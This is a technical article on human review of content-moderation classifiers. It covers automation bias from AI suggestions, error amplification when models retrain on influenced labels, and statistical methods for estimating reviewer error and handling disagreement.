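Measuring this effect in practice requires experiments in which people label the same items with and without suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each quote. One group worked unaided, and three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers. The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels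 that the workers also chose.

| Workers who had to choose the label | No suggestions | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The change in labels raised GPT-4's measured F1, even though its output was the same in both comparisons. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. The change also affected how common a theme appeared to be in the conversations. Unaided workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while workers who saw suggestions found it in 19.

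A majority vote doesn't remove this effect. All five people had seen the same suggestion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who judged independently. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect either, since the overlap exceeded 80% in all three groups.

Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Some of the shift in labels may be real improvement, because a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a reader overlooked. The experiment can't separate this from anchoring, since the themes are subjective and the only labels to compare against came from crowdworkers who saw no suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues add that experts might be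 harder to influence than crowdworkers.

The advertising trial in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* used a company's internal reviewers, one of whom reviewed the same 60 ads twice. That reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the machine's findings on screen, and in 19% two weeks later with the findings hidden.

Reviewers in the trial accepted 75% of the findings about the product. People who had not seen the machine's output also labelled 120 scenes from other ads, and by these blind labels only 46% of the scenes the machine flagged were defective. If its precision on the reviewed ads was also 46%, the formula above implies that reviewers accepted about 54% of the wrong findings. But the reviewed ads probably contained more defects than the blind-labelled scenes, which would mean that reviewers accepted a smaller share. The actual share is unknown because nobody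 labelled the reviewed ads blind before the findings appeared.

Blind labels have errors too. One reviewer saw the ads both with and without the findings. Without them, this reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With findings on screen, the same reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. Some of the gap between the two conditions is probably due to defects the reviewer missed while tiring. But haste doesn't explain the whole gap. In blind reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median with findings shown, still only 35% of scenes were marked, while most reviewers who saw the findings marked 65% on the same ads.

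Reviewers rejected 153 of 187 flags from the tool that checked pronunciation. A reviewer can tell whether a narrator mispronounced a word by listening once, but has to compare a product carefully with photographs to tell whether its shape is slightly wrong. This may be why the findings influenced judgments about the product so much more. Judging hate speech that depends on context is probably more like judging the product.

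### Suggestions that improve decisions

Suggestions can help reviewers make better decisions, so hiding all of them would lose that benefit. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system at Google in which models trained on earlier ratings gave raters "hints" about where violations might be. The raters had limited time to check long videos against hundreds of detailed policies. The first version showed the models' scores as a line graph along the video's timeline, and the second marked suggested segments on the timeline for raters to accept or reject. The team then retrained the models on the raters' labels.

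The experiments used 400 generalist raters and 150 experts, who normally checked other raters' work and had no fixed productivity targets. One expert and two generalists reviewed each video independently, and the expert's decision counted as correct. On a sample of live traffic, the graph raised the generalists' precision by 9.8% and their recall by 1.4%, compared with working without hints. Adding the suggested segments raised precision by another 10.0% and recall by another 5.6%. Raters also marked 24% more segments per video than with the graph alone, and took 3% more time.

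The hint models also improved. Deodhar and colleagues measured them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), which is 1 for a model that ranks all violations above all harmless segments and roughly the prevalence of violations for a model that guesses. Over three months with the graph in use, the number of positive labels grew by 12% to 13% in three policy areas. AUCPR rose by 4.9% for nudity, 5.9% for sexually suggestive content and 8.6% for illegal acts. The test labels came from reviews without model-generated segments, which guards against the kind of inflated score that GPT-4 received in the crowdworker experiment. However, Deodhar and colleagues did not train a comparison model on an equal number of unassisted labels, so the gain may come from having more labels, even if the hints anchored some of them.

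Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of automation bias. Most of the segments that raters submitted (56%) didn't overlap with any suggestion, which is good evidence that raters kept looking for themselves. Raters also accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% precision for which the team had tuned the model. This evidence is weaker, because raters who accepted 35% of the suggestions at random would have come equally close. Deodhar and colleagues also describe the experts as looking "beyond" the suggestions, so it seems the experts could see them. If so, experts and generalists may have shared some errors that the comparison between them couldn't detect.

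*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Google pilot in which raters also made better decisions when a language model highlighted keywords in the text they were reviewing. Over two weeks, their recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the preceding two weeks, with no significant change in review time. The raters had volunteered, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Thomas and colleagues list the risk of biasing raters towards the model, but the pilot didn't measure it.

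### Retraining on decisions that the model influenced

None of these experiments ran the loop for many rounds. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated it on about 31,000 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, using a model that predicts which patients will die. They modeled a doctor who trusts a wrong prediction of death and gives a patient painkillers instead of treatment. The patient then dies, which makes the prediction look right. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died" with a probability that represented the doctor's trust. It then retrained the model on the changed labels. A reviewer who confirms a false flag likewise changes the label to match the model's error.

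They tracked the false positive rate, which here is the share of surviving patients whom the model predicts will die. It started at 20% and rose with each update if doctors always trusted the model. The team reset the threshold at each update to hold the rate at 20%, but this failed because the altered labels counted many false alarms as correct predictions. AUROC stayed stable because it measures only how the model ranks patients, and scores can all rise without changing that ranking. A platform that monitors only AUROC could therefore miss the problem.

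The rise was slower when doctors trusted the model less. In one test on data from successive years, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained on the altered labels, but one retrained on the correct labels did best. The case for regular retraining therefore depends on having labels that the model hasn't influenced.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied what makes the damage worse. They found that:

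- Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models when the initial false positive rate was 20%, because they can fit the wrong labels more closely.
- Frequent retraining on recent data alone did more harm than retraining on all the data so far, which included correct labels from before deployment.
- Methods for finding the corrupted labels worked poorly, and on one credit dataset none of them beat random guessing.

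The best remedy on the hospital data was to discard every new case that the model had predicted as positive. This would rarely be practical for a moderation team. In the running example, it would mean discarding all 8,000 reviewed posts, including the 600 overrides.

These simulations show how the loop can behave, but the researchers chose how often a wrong prediction changes a label. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) based their simulation on CHARTwatch, a real system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts to choose realistic settings. They estimated a loss of less than 2% in AUROC at each retraining, but the losses accumulate. A correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration,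 and the record then looks like a false alarm. This mechanism differs from anchoring, so the estimate is weak evidence of how fast anchoring would harm a moderation classifier. It does show that a loop can do damage too slowly for a team to notice after one update.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

People don't always follow a wrong suggestion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked some high-risk calls for mandatory investigation, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault sometimes gave the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were miscalculated.

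Workers still investigated about 45% of calls, but their choices followed the tool's scores more closely than before. They were also more likely to go against a score when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory mark, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. The agency offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose displayed scores were too low, and in 15% of the other investigated cases.

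This is strong evidence that experienced staff can notice faulty scores in real work, but it applies only partly to moderation. A score counted as wrong here if the model would have produced a different one from the right inputs. Workers could look up the correct information, which the model lacked, in the county's records. A moderator often judges the same text as the classifier and has no better source to consult. Workers often noticed scores that were too low, but outside the highest range there was no similarly clear pattern for scores that were too high, which are the equivalent of false flags.

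De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original records and experience from before the tool helped workers resist it. Their study looked back at past decisions, so it couldn't test either explanation. Staff hired after the tool was introduced might rely on it more. The crowdworkers who followed GPT-4 had neither advantage. A platform's reviewers may not resemble either group, so the platform should measure how often they accept wrong flags.

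### Keeping some judgments independent

**Blind review of a random share.** A platform can send a random sample of posts to reviewers who can't see the classifier's decision. In the running example, where reviewers accept a quarter of wrong flags, a blind second review of 400 of the 7,400 confirmed posts would find about 11 harmless ones. Scaled to all 7,400, that suggests about 200 wrong confirmations in the log. By chance alone, the count could fall anywhere from about 5 to 17, and ordinary reviewer error would add to the uncertainty.

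The 400 reviews would increase the month's workload by 5%. If every post in the queue comes from the classifier, hiding the flag achieves little, because the reviewer knows that the classifier flagged it. Mixing in 400 unflagged posts would solve this but raise the extra workload to 10%. If the platform draws those posts at random, they also serve as a random audit. Each blind review may take less time than an assisted one. In the advertising trial, a blind review took a median of 2.9 minutes, compared with 4.1 with findings on screen. But blind reviewers lose the help that suggestions give, so a platform might use assisted review for most enforcement and keep blind review for measurement and part of the training data.

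Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend that clinicians record an opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards. In moderation, the first answer would give a blind label, and the second could determine what happens to the post. Comparing them shows how often the suggestion changes a reviewer's mind, but not whether the change was right. Reviewers have to decide twice, which Adam and colleagues consider feasible only for a random fraction of cases. The extra time could be substantial on long videos, since the Google graph had cut review time by 20% on policy-violating videos longer than 30 minutes.

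Thomas and colleagues propose a cheaper variant in which the model and a person rate each item separately, and more people review the item only if the two disagree. In their test data, half of which broke a policy, the model and the original raters disagreed on 7.4% of decisions, so most items would need only one human review. The method doesn't catch mistakes that the model and the person share, because items they agree on get no further check.

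The log should record whether the reviewer saw the score or the flag, any highlighted text or preselected answer, and whether the reviewer decided before or after seeing them. Storage is cheap, but engineers have to update the logging whenever they change the review screen. They can't reliably reconstruct this information later. In Allegheny County, researchers could study the faulty scores only because the county had kept a record of what workers saw, and they couldn't reproduce the fault on older calls.

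**Less weight for assisted agreement.** A team can also train on assisted confirmations with less confidence than on blind ones. An arbitrary discount can do harm, however. If the team in the example gives each of its 7,400 confirmations half the weight of an override, violations make up 86% of the weighted data, below the true 90%, and the retrained classifier may become too lenient. A better method is to replace the label 1 with the estimated chance that a confirmed post really breaks the rule,

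P / (P + a(1 − P)).

This is 0.97 in the example and would be 0.80 if only half of the flags were right. The correction takes almost no computing time, but it needs an estimate of a, which can only come from blind reviews. Each kind of violation should have its own estimate, because reviewers who reject most wrong flags about nudity may still accept many about hate speech.

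## How often an override is itself a mistake

Anchored reviewers confirm false flags, but reviewers also mistakenly clear posts that break the rule. They may be tired, fail to recognise a slur or overlook one line of a long post. The log records each of these mistakes as an override, and retraining on it teaches the classifier to pass a violation it had caught. Both the classifier and the reviewers affect how common these overrides are.

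### The share of overrides that are right

Let p be the classifier's precision and e the reviewers' error rate, meaning the chance that a reviewer judges a post wrongly. A right override needs a false flag, which has probability 1 − p, and a correct review, which has probability 1 − e. A wrong override needs a correct flag and a mistaken review. The share of overrides that are right is therefore

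(1 − p)(1 − e) / [(1 − p)(1 − e) + pe].

In the running example, p is 0.90. If e is 0.05, reviewers clear 760 of the 800 false flags, but they also clear 360 of the 7,200 real violations. Now suppose the team raises the classifier's precision to 98% and it still flags 8,000 posts a month. Reviewers clear 152 of the 160 false flags and 392 of the 7,840 real violations, so most of their overrides are now mistakes, even though e is still 0.05.

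| | Precision 90% | Precision 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 760 | 152 |
| Wrong overrides | 360 | 392 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 68% | 28% |
| Share right if a second, independent reviewer must agree | 98% | 88% |

The break-even point is e = 1 − p, where the reviewers' error rate equals the share of the classifier's flags that are wrong. If reviewers err more often than that, a single reviewer's override is more likely to be wrong than right.

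The damage from reviewer errors depends on which part of the log the team trains on. At 98% precision, reviewers mislabel 400 of the 8,000 flagged posts, or 5% (392 violations and 8 harmless posts). If a share v of a group of similar posts breaks the rule, reviewers with error rate e mark v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e of the group as violations. As long as e is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when v is. A model that learns these rates from all the reviewed posts will therefore put the group on the right side of a 50% threshold. A model trained only on the overrides learns from 544 posts labelled "harmless", of which 392 break the rule.

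Reviewer error also distorts the platform's estimate of precision. With 1,120 overrides among 8,000 flags, precision appears to be 86% when it is actually 90%. At a true precision of 98%, it appears to be 93%. A team that knows the reviewer error rate e can correct for this, because precision equals 1 − (o − e)/(1 − 2e), where o is the share of flags that reviewers override. Anchoring raises the estimate, so the two errors can partly cancel out.

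The formula uses the same error rate, e, for both kinds of mistake, but an override is wrong only when a reviewer clears a real violation. If reviewers clear 5% of violations and also accept a quarter of the false flags, as in the anchoring example, the log at 90% precision holds 600 correct overrides and 360 wrong ones. That makes 62.5% of the overrides correct.

The value of p should match the kind of post being judged. A classifier with 98% precision overall may still misjudge one type of joke so often that only 20% of the jokes it flags break the rule. By the formula, 99% of the overrides on those jokes are right. A team that distrusted every override because overall precision is high would discard these corrections, which are among the most useful in the log. The team should work out p separately for each policy and language, and for different ranges of score.

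By the same arithmetic, overrides are much more likely to be wrong on unflagged posts, because so few of those posts break the rule. In the earlier random audit of 2,000 unflagged posts, reviewers with a 5% error rate would mark about 100 harmless posts as violations, alongside five or so real ones. Their error rate is probably far lower on ordinary posts, most of which are plainly harmless. But even a rate of 0.5% would add ten wrong overrides to the five or six right ones, so every violation found in an audit is worth checking again.

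### When the second reviewer makes the same mistake

If reviewers have an error rate of e, each independent reviewer who agrees with an override multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − e)/e, which is 19 when e is 5%. At 98% precision, requiring a second reviewer to agree keeps 144 of the 152 right overrides and only about 20 of the 392 wrong ones. Only overrides need a second review, so this adds 544 reviews, or 7% more work.

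The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to be wrong about a post that the first reviewer got wrong. This is rarely true, because some posts are harder than others. Suppose reviewers err on 41% of hard posts and 1% of easy ones, and that one post in ten is hard, among violations and harmless posts alike. Their average error rate is still 5%, but two reviewers working separately both clear a violation 1.7% of the time instead of 0.25%. At 98% precision, the second reviewer upholds about 133 wrong overrides and 147 right ones, so the share of upheld overrides that are right falls from 88% to 53%.

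This problem is worse with language models. At TikTok, Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model often gives the same label as the first, which makes a majority vote among them nearly pointless. If the second reviewer always repeats the first one's decision, the share of correct overrides stays at 28%.

A reviewer who can see the earlier decision may also copy it. In a short paper from Google, *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, Yang, Smart and Theron (2023) propose testing for this with two groups of reviewers, only one of which sees the previous result. Where auditors can't change the process, they suggest comparing groups before and after a change in what one of them sees. They illustrate their methods on synthetic data, so they don't estimate how large the effect is on a real platform.

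### Estimating each reviewer's error rate

The 5% error rate is only an illustration, and real rates vary with the content. On test sets with about equal numbers of violations and harmless videos, Chen and colleagues' best automated labeller missed 5% of poor-quality videos but 25% of sexually suggestive ones. If 90% of flags for sexually suggestive content were correct, and this labeller reviewed them with the same error rates as in the test, fewer than 30% of its overrides would be right.

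A platform can measure e directly by mixing posts with settled answers into the review queue. It would need about 1,800 such posts to estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point. That may be practical for a whole team, but not for each reviewer on each policy.

Platforms can measure agreement between reviewers more cheaply, but raw agreement has the same weakness as in OpenAI's audits, since two people who each tag 1% of posts as scams at random agree 98% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, annotators agreed on more than 97% of tweets about both scams and adult content, but average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for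 adult content. Kappa can reveal a vague rule or a hard category, but not which of two disagreeing reviewers is right.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates error rates when nobody knows the right answers. It needs several labels for at least some of the items. For yes/no decisions, it estimates the prevalence π of violations among the reviewed posts and two rates for each reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the reviewer marks as violations, and specificity is the share of harmless posts that the reviewer clears. These rates make up the reviewer's confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each label for each true label. With more than two categories, the matrix also covers mistakes such as labelling hate speech as spam. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, guidance from TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety staff, also separates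 taking the wrong action from acting on a harmless post or missing a violation.

*DAiSEE* (2016), a project that used the method to label video clips, sets out the procedure in four steps, which for moderation would be:

1. Guess the right label for each post from the labels that reviewers gave it, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate each reviewer's error rates.
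3. Recalculate the most likely label for each post, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the usual version, step 3 gives each post a probability q of breaking the rule. The odds q/(1 − q) start at π/(1 − π). For each reviewer who labeled the post, the method multiplies the odds by the chance that the reviewer would give that label to a violation, divided by the chance that they would give it to a harmless post.

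Suppose that 90% of flagged posts break the rule. Ana marks 95% of violations correctly, while Ben and Carl each clear 40% of them. All three clear 95% of harmless posts. If Ana confirms a flag that Ben and Carl both reject, a majority vote would record an override. But by the formula, the odds that the post breaks the rule are 9 × (0.95/0.05) × (0.40/0.95)², or about 30 to 1, so the override is very probably a mistake.

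The next round of step 2 uses that probability. The pseudo-code in *SkillAggregation* (2024) calculates a reviewer's sensitivity as the sum of q over the posts the reviewer marked as violations, divided by the sum of q over all posts. This post therefore counts as 0.97 of a violation that Ben and Carl missed, and their estimated sensitivity falls slightly.

*BayesPath* (2026) applied a version of this method to a model that identifies tissue from microscope slides and, without any correct labels, found the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle. The model votes several times on each slide, and *BayesPath* scales those votes so that together they count as one. A platform that uses the same language model to review a post five times should scale the votes in a similar way, because they are not independent.

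Yes/no labels from two reviewers can't determine the error rates, because the two-by-two table of counts supplies only three independent numbers and the model has five unknowns. With three reviewers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Even then, swapping the meanings of "violation" and "harmless" fits the labels equally well, and the fitting procedure may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Including some labels known to be correct helps with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combined labels from two language models, used 400 human annotations to set the starting values.

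The independence assumption is harder to fix. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent given the true label, so when several reviewers misread a hard post in the same way, it assigns a high probability to the wrong label. It also assumes that every item belongs to a definite class. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from language models, shows that if quality is continuous, this second assumption causes an error that adding more items can't remove. Offensiveness is probably continuous too.

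Facebook extended Dawid and Skene's model in a system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), which it used to measure violation rates, assess reviewers and reduce the number of reviews (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020). In experiments, CLARA's estimates of violation rates stayed accurate when reviewer quality changed. This would help in cases like the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, which Meta traced to changes in its reviewers' labelling.

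An accompanying article, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (2020), lists what CLARA estimates: the prevalence of each label, a confusion matrix for each reviewer, the true label of each item, and the spread of classifier scores for each true label. Estimating the spread of scores lets CLARA treat the classifier as an "artificial reviewer" and use its score as evidence alongside the human labels.

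CLARA sends a post for another review only when confidence in the current answer is too low. If the classifier has 98% precision and reviewers have a 5% error rate, one confirmation puts the chance of a violation at 99.9%, and a second review would be wasted. After one override, the chance is still 72%, so the post should go to another reviewer. A rule like this concentrates the extra reviews on overrides. In production, Facebook found that CLARA could reduce the number of reviews by up to 20% compared with majority voting. The published curve of accuracy against the number of reviews comes from simulated labels and mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of live decisions.

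If the team uses the score as evidence and then retrains the same classifier on the results, the classifier's own score becomes part of its training labels. In the example of the misjudged jokes, a high score would count against every correct override. If reviewers saw the score, it also counts twice, directly and through its effect on their decisions. It is safer to use the score to choose which posts get another review, and to take the training labels from blind human decisions alone.

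Meta's successor to CLARA, Theodon, allows prevalence and each reviewer's accuracy to vary with the classifier's score. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* on film-review sentences, each labeled by three crowdworkers. AUCPR was 0.893 for majority voting, 0.928 for a version of Dawid and Skene's model and 0.965 for Theodon. Majority voting is at a disadvantage on this measure because a yes/no result can't rank sentences by certainty. But even the fraction of positive votes reached only 0.917, slightly below the classifier alone, at 0.921.

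As the score rose, the most active crowdworker in that dataset correctly identified more of the positive sentences and fewer of the negative ones. If moderators behave similarly, they rarely clear a violation with a very high score and more often clear one near the threshold. The share of overrides that are correct would then fall less steeply as precision rises than a constant e implies, at least for the highest-scoring posts.

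CLARA and Theodon came before language models took over much review work. The 2026 papers apply Dawid and Skene's model mainly to language models and other automated judges, where shared mistakes are a greater concern than with people.

### Asking the same reviewer twice

A platform can also show a reviewer the same post twice, some time apart, and count how often the decision changes. This self-consistency check doesn't require a second reviewer or a known correct answer. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that it is particularly useful for subjective tasks, because we can expect a person to give consistent answers even when other people disagree with them.

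People often change their decision when they label the same item again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four language tasks, then to label them again two weeks later. They repeated their decision on whether a text was offensive 74.4% of the time, and averaged 74.2% across all four tasks. Two workers agreed on offensiveness 68.3% of the time, so people were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with others. The researchers picked items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and a normal review queue would contain many easier ones.

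*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found higher figures in a small exercise with five members of a research team. They labelled similar toxic texts consistently 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the labelling scheme. Because the texts were not identical, some of the differences in labels may have been justified.

These figures imply a minimum error rate. If a reviewer judges the same post twice, with the same chance e of error each time, the two decisions differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 5% would produce different decisions on 9.5% of posts. The crowdworkers changed 25.6% of their decisions about offensiveness, which implies an error rate of at least 15% on those difficult items, assuming each has one right answer. The true rate may be higher, because errors concentrated on a few posts cause fewer changes than the same number spread evenly. A reviewer who has misunderstood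 a rule may also make the same mistake every time and so appear consistent.

A moderation team could repeat 400 of its 8,000 monthly reviews in this way. If the error rate e is 5%, about 38 decisions should change, and chance variation would put the estimate of e between roughly 3% and 7%. The two reviews have to be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory. Few researchers make this check. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported it.

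### Finding wrong labels after they enter the training set

OpenAI used human audits and a search for suspicious labels to check the data for its 2022 moderation classifier. In the audits, Markov and colleagues treated the auditor's label as correct and calculated the annotators' F1 for each category, which showed where annotators needed retraining. Regular meetings about borderline cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors led to clearer instructions.

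Auditing twenty items in each category can expose a rule that annotators have misunderstood, but it can't measure a small error rate. If each label had a 5% chance of being wrong, an audit of twenty would find no errors 36% of the time. Getting a useful estimate of the e in the formula requires combining results from many audits.

To find individual mistakes, the team periodically split its training data into two halves and trained a separate model on each. Each model then scored the other half, because a model can memorise a wrong label it was trained on and reproduce it. Where a model's prediction differed from the existing label, the team marked the item as suspect. It then audited a random sample of the suspects, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the suspects.

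Relabelling has the same break-even point as overriding. If annotators have an error rate of e, about that share of the suspects will have wrong labels afterwards, however many were wrong before. At an error rate of 5%, relabelling 1,000 suspects leaves about 50 wrong labels, which is an improvement if 300 were wrong to begin with but makes the data worse if only 30 were. OpenAI's 30% cutoff is well above the break-even point and also saves annotators' time.

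In an override log, this search would flag many of the 392 wrong overrides at 98% precision, because reviewers confirmed the classifier's decisions on most similar posts. It would also flag correct overrides that don't fit the patterns the model learned. If people review the flagged overrides again, as they did at OpenAI, they can keep the correct ones. Reversing the flagged labels automatically would delete the corrections the classifier most needs. If reviewers make the same mistake throughout the data, both models learn it and neither flags it.

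Cleanlab's *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators* describes open-source software that combines people's labels with predictions from a model that hasn't trained on those items. The software scores each annotator, label and consensus label, so a team can send the least trustworthy labels for another review.

### Learning from decisions on which experts agree

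Most logs contain only one human decision per post, so reviewers can't be compared directly. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) infer agreement indirectly by training a model to predict an expert's decision from the features of a case. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and it predicts one decision with at least 95% probability, experts have nearly always made that decision in similar cases.

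That agreement may come from a single person. If one reviewer handles all the night-time reports, the model may just have learned that reviewer's habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They count a case as consistent if the actual decision matches the prediction and either no expert noticeably affects the prediction or many experts do, nearly all in the same direction.

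The final model trains on the expert's decision in consistent cases and on a recorded outcome, such as whether a hospital admitted the patient, in the rest. In simulations with emergency-department records, 20 imaginary triage staff accurately recognised patients who needed priority because of age or severe pain, but guessed about younger patients without pain who would later be admitted. A model trained on the combined labels had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for one trained only on admissions and 0.54 for one trained only on staff decisions. In real data from child-welfare hotlines, the method improved precision on high-risk cases that the recorded outcome didn't capture.

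Moderation decisions rarely have a later outcome to check them against, so a platform would have to adapt the method. It could accept overrides on kinds of post that many reviewers consistently clear, and send the remaining overrides to a second, blind reviewer. The 95% cutoff might need loosening, because reviewers who make random mistakes 5% of the time clear even a completely harmless type of post only 95% of the time.

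The method depends on experts being right when they agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that this can't be tested from the decisions alone. When half of the simulated staff turned away every woman, the model trained on the combined labels still did slightly better than the one trained on admissions alone, with an AUROC of 0.82. When all the staff turned away every woman, the combined model learned the bias and its AUROC fell to 0.60. There was a warning sign that could be seen without knowing the right answers. The gap between the model's selection rates for women and men changed by 59 percentage points when the combined labels replaced admissions, compared with 10 to 21 points in the scenarios that the method handled well.

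The equivalent on a platform would be a team of reviewers who all clear insults in a dialect none of them speaks. Their overrides would pass a second review, a self-consistency check and a test of agreement across reviewers. To find the mistake, the platform would need someone who understands the dialect to judge a sample of the cleared posts.

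## When reviewers disagree for good reasons

A careful reviewer may override a flag because the rule is vague, because it has changed, or because the reviewer can see something the classifier can't. Estimates of reviewer error usually depend on the assumption that every post has one right answer and that, when two reviewers disagree, one of them must be wrong. Retraining alone is the right response to only one of the five causes in the table.

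| Cause of the override | What further blind reviews show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | Nearly all reviewers clear the post, even from the text alone | Retrain |
| Reviewer error | Nearly all reviewers confirm the flag | Correct the label and coach the reviewer |
| Unclear rule | Reviewers split, and most repeat their own answer later | Rewrite the rule |
| Changed rule | Reviewers agree under each version, but the versions give different answers | Relabel old posts under the new rule |
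| Missing context | Reviewers clear the post when they see the conversation and confirm the flag when they don't | Add inputs to the classifier |

To tell these apart, a platform can give a sample of overridden posts to several more reviewers who can't see the flag, the first decision or each other's answers. Half the reviewers should see only what the classifier saw, and the other half should see the whole conversation. In the running example, having six reviewers check each of 100 overrides would add 600 reviews a month, or 7.5% more work. If the log records policy versions, the team doesn't need extra reviews to find the cases where a rule changed.

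Suppose someone writes "I'm going to kill you tonight" to a friend before an online game. The classifier flags it as a threat based only on the message, and a reviewer reads the conversation and clears it. Both decisions are reasonable given the information available to each. If the team retrains on the message alone with the label "harmless", the classifier will also give a lower score to the same words sent to a former partner.

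Adding the conversation as an input may not be enough. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) studied 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had rated one at a time. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so Haiku wrongly found that toxicity rises with depth. Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply. When shown the earlier comment, human raters found a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies, while every language model tested found a weaker one. A team that adds an input should therefore check that the classifier uses it as reviewers do.

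A stable split between reviewers is the hardest pattern to interpret. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, trace disagreement to flaws in the task (such as unclear guidelines), ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Asking reviewers which words of the rule they relied on can help identify the cause. If they read "dehumanising" differently, a clearer definition may lead them to agree. If they agree on the definition but not on whether a joke is dehumanising, they may be judging the harm differently.

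### Standards that shift during review

Reviewers can also change the standard they apply even when the written rule stays the same. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people grading language model outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they developed those criteria partly through the grading itself. Some also gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so consistent labels don't always reflect what a reviewer thinks.

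*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It discusses whether their standards really changed or they were reacting to the particular outputs shown, which may have narrowed their attention. Neither study tested moderators, who work from a written rule and so probably drift less than people inventing their own criteria.

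Retraining could itself cause such a shift. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, warn that a classifier can change how common some kinds of item are, and that raters may then categorise borderline items differently. For example, if a retrained classifier stops sending crude jokes to review, reviewers may become stricter about the milder jokes they still see.

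A platform can check whether its reviewers' standard has shifted when it repeats old reviews to measure consistency. Random errors should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. If 30 of 38 changed decisions went from "harmless" to "violation", the reviewers' standard has probably become stricter. The older labels then need the same treatment as labels made under an old policy.

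### What seven votes against three should teach

Suppose ten reviewers judge a joke about a religious group's clothing, and seven say that it breaks the hate-speech rule. A majority vote gives it the label 1, the same as a post that all ten would remove. Classifiers commonly train by minimising cross-entropy, which for a score p and a training label y is

−y·ln p − (1 − y)·ln(1 − p).

If y is 1, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the scores of such jokes towards 1. If y is 0.7, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. A label like 0.7, which records how reviewers split, is called a soft label.

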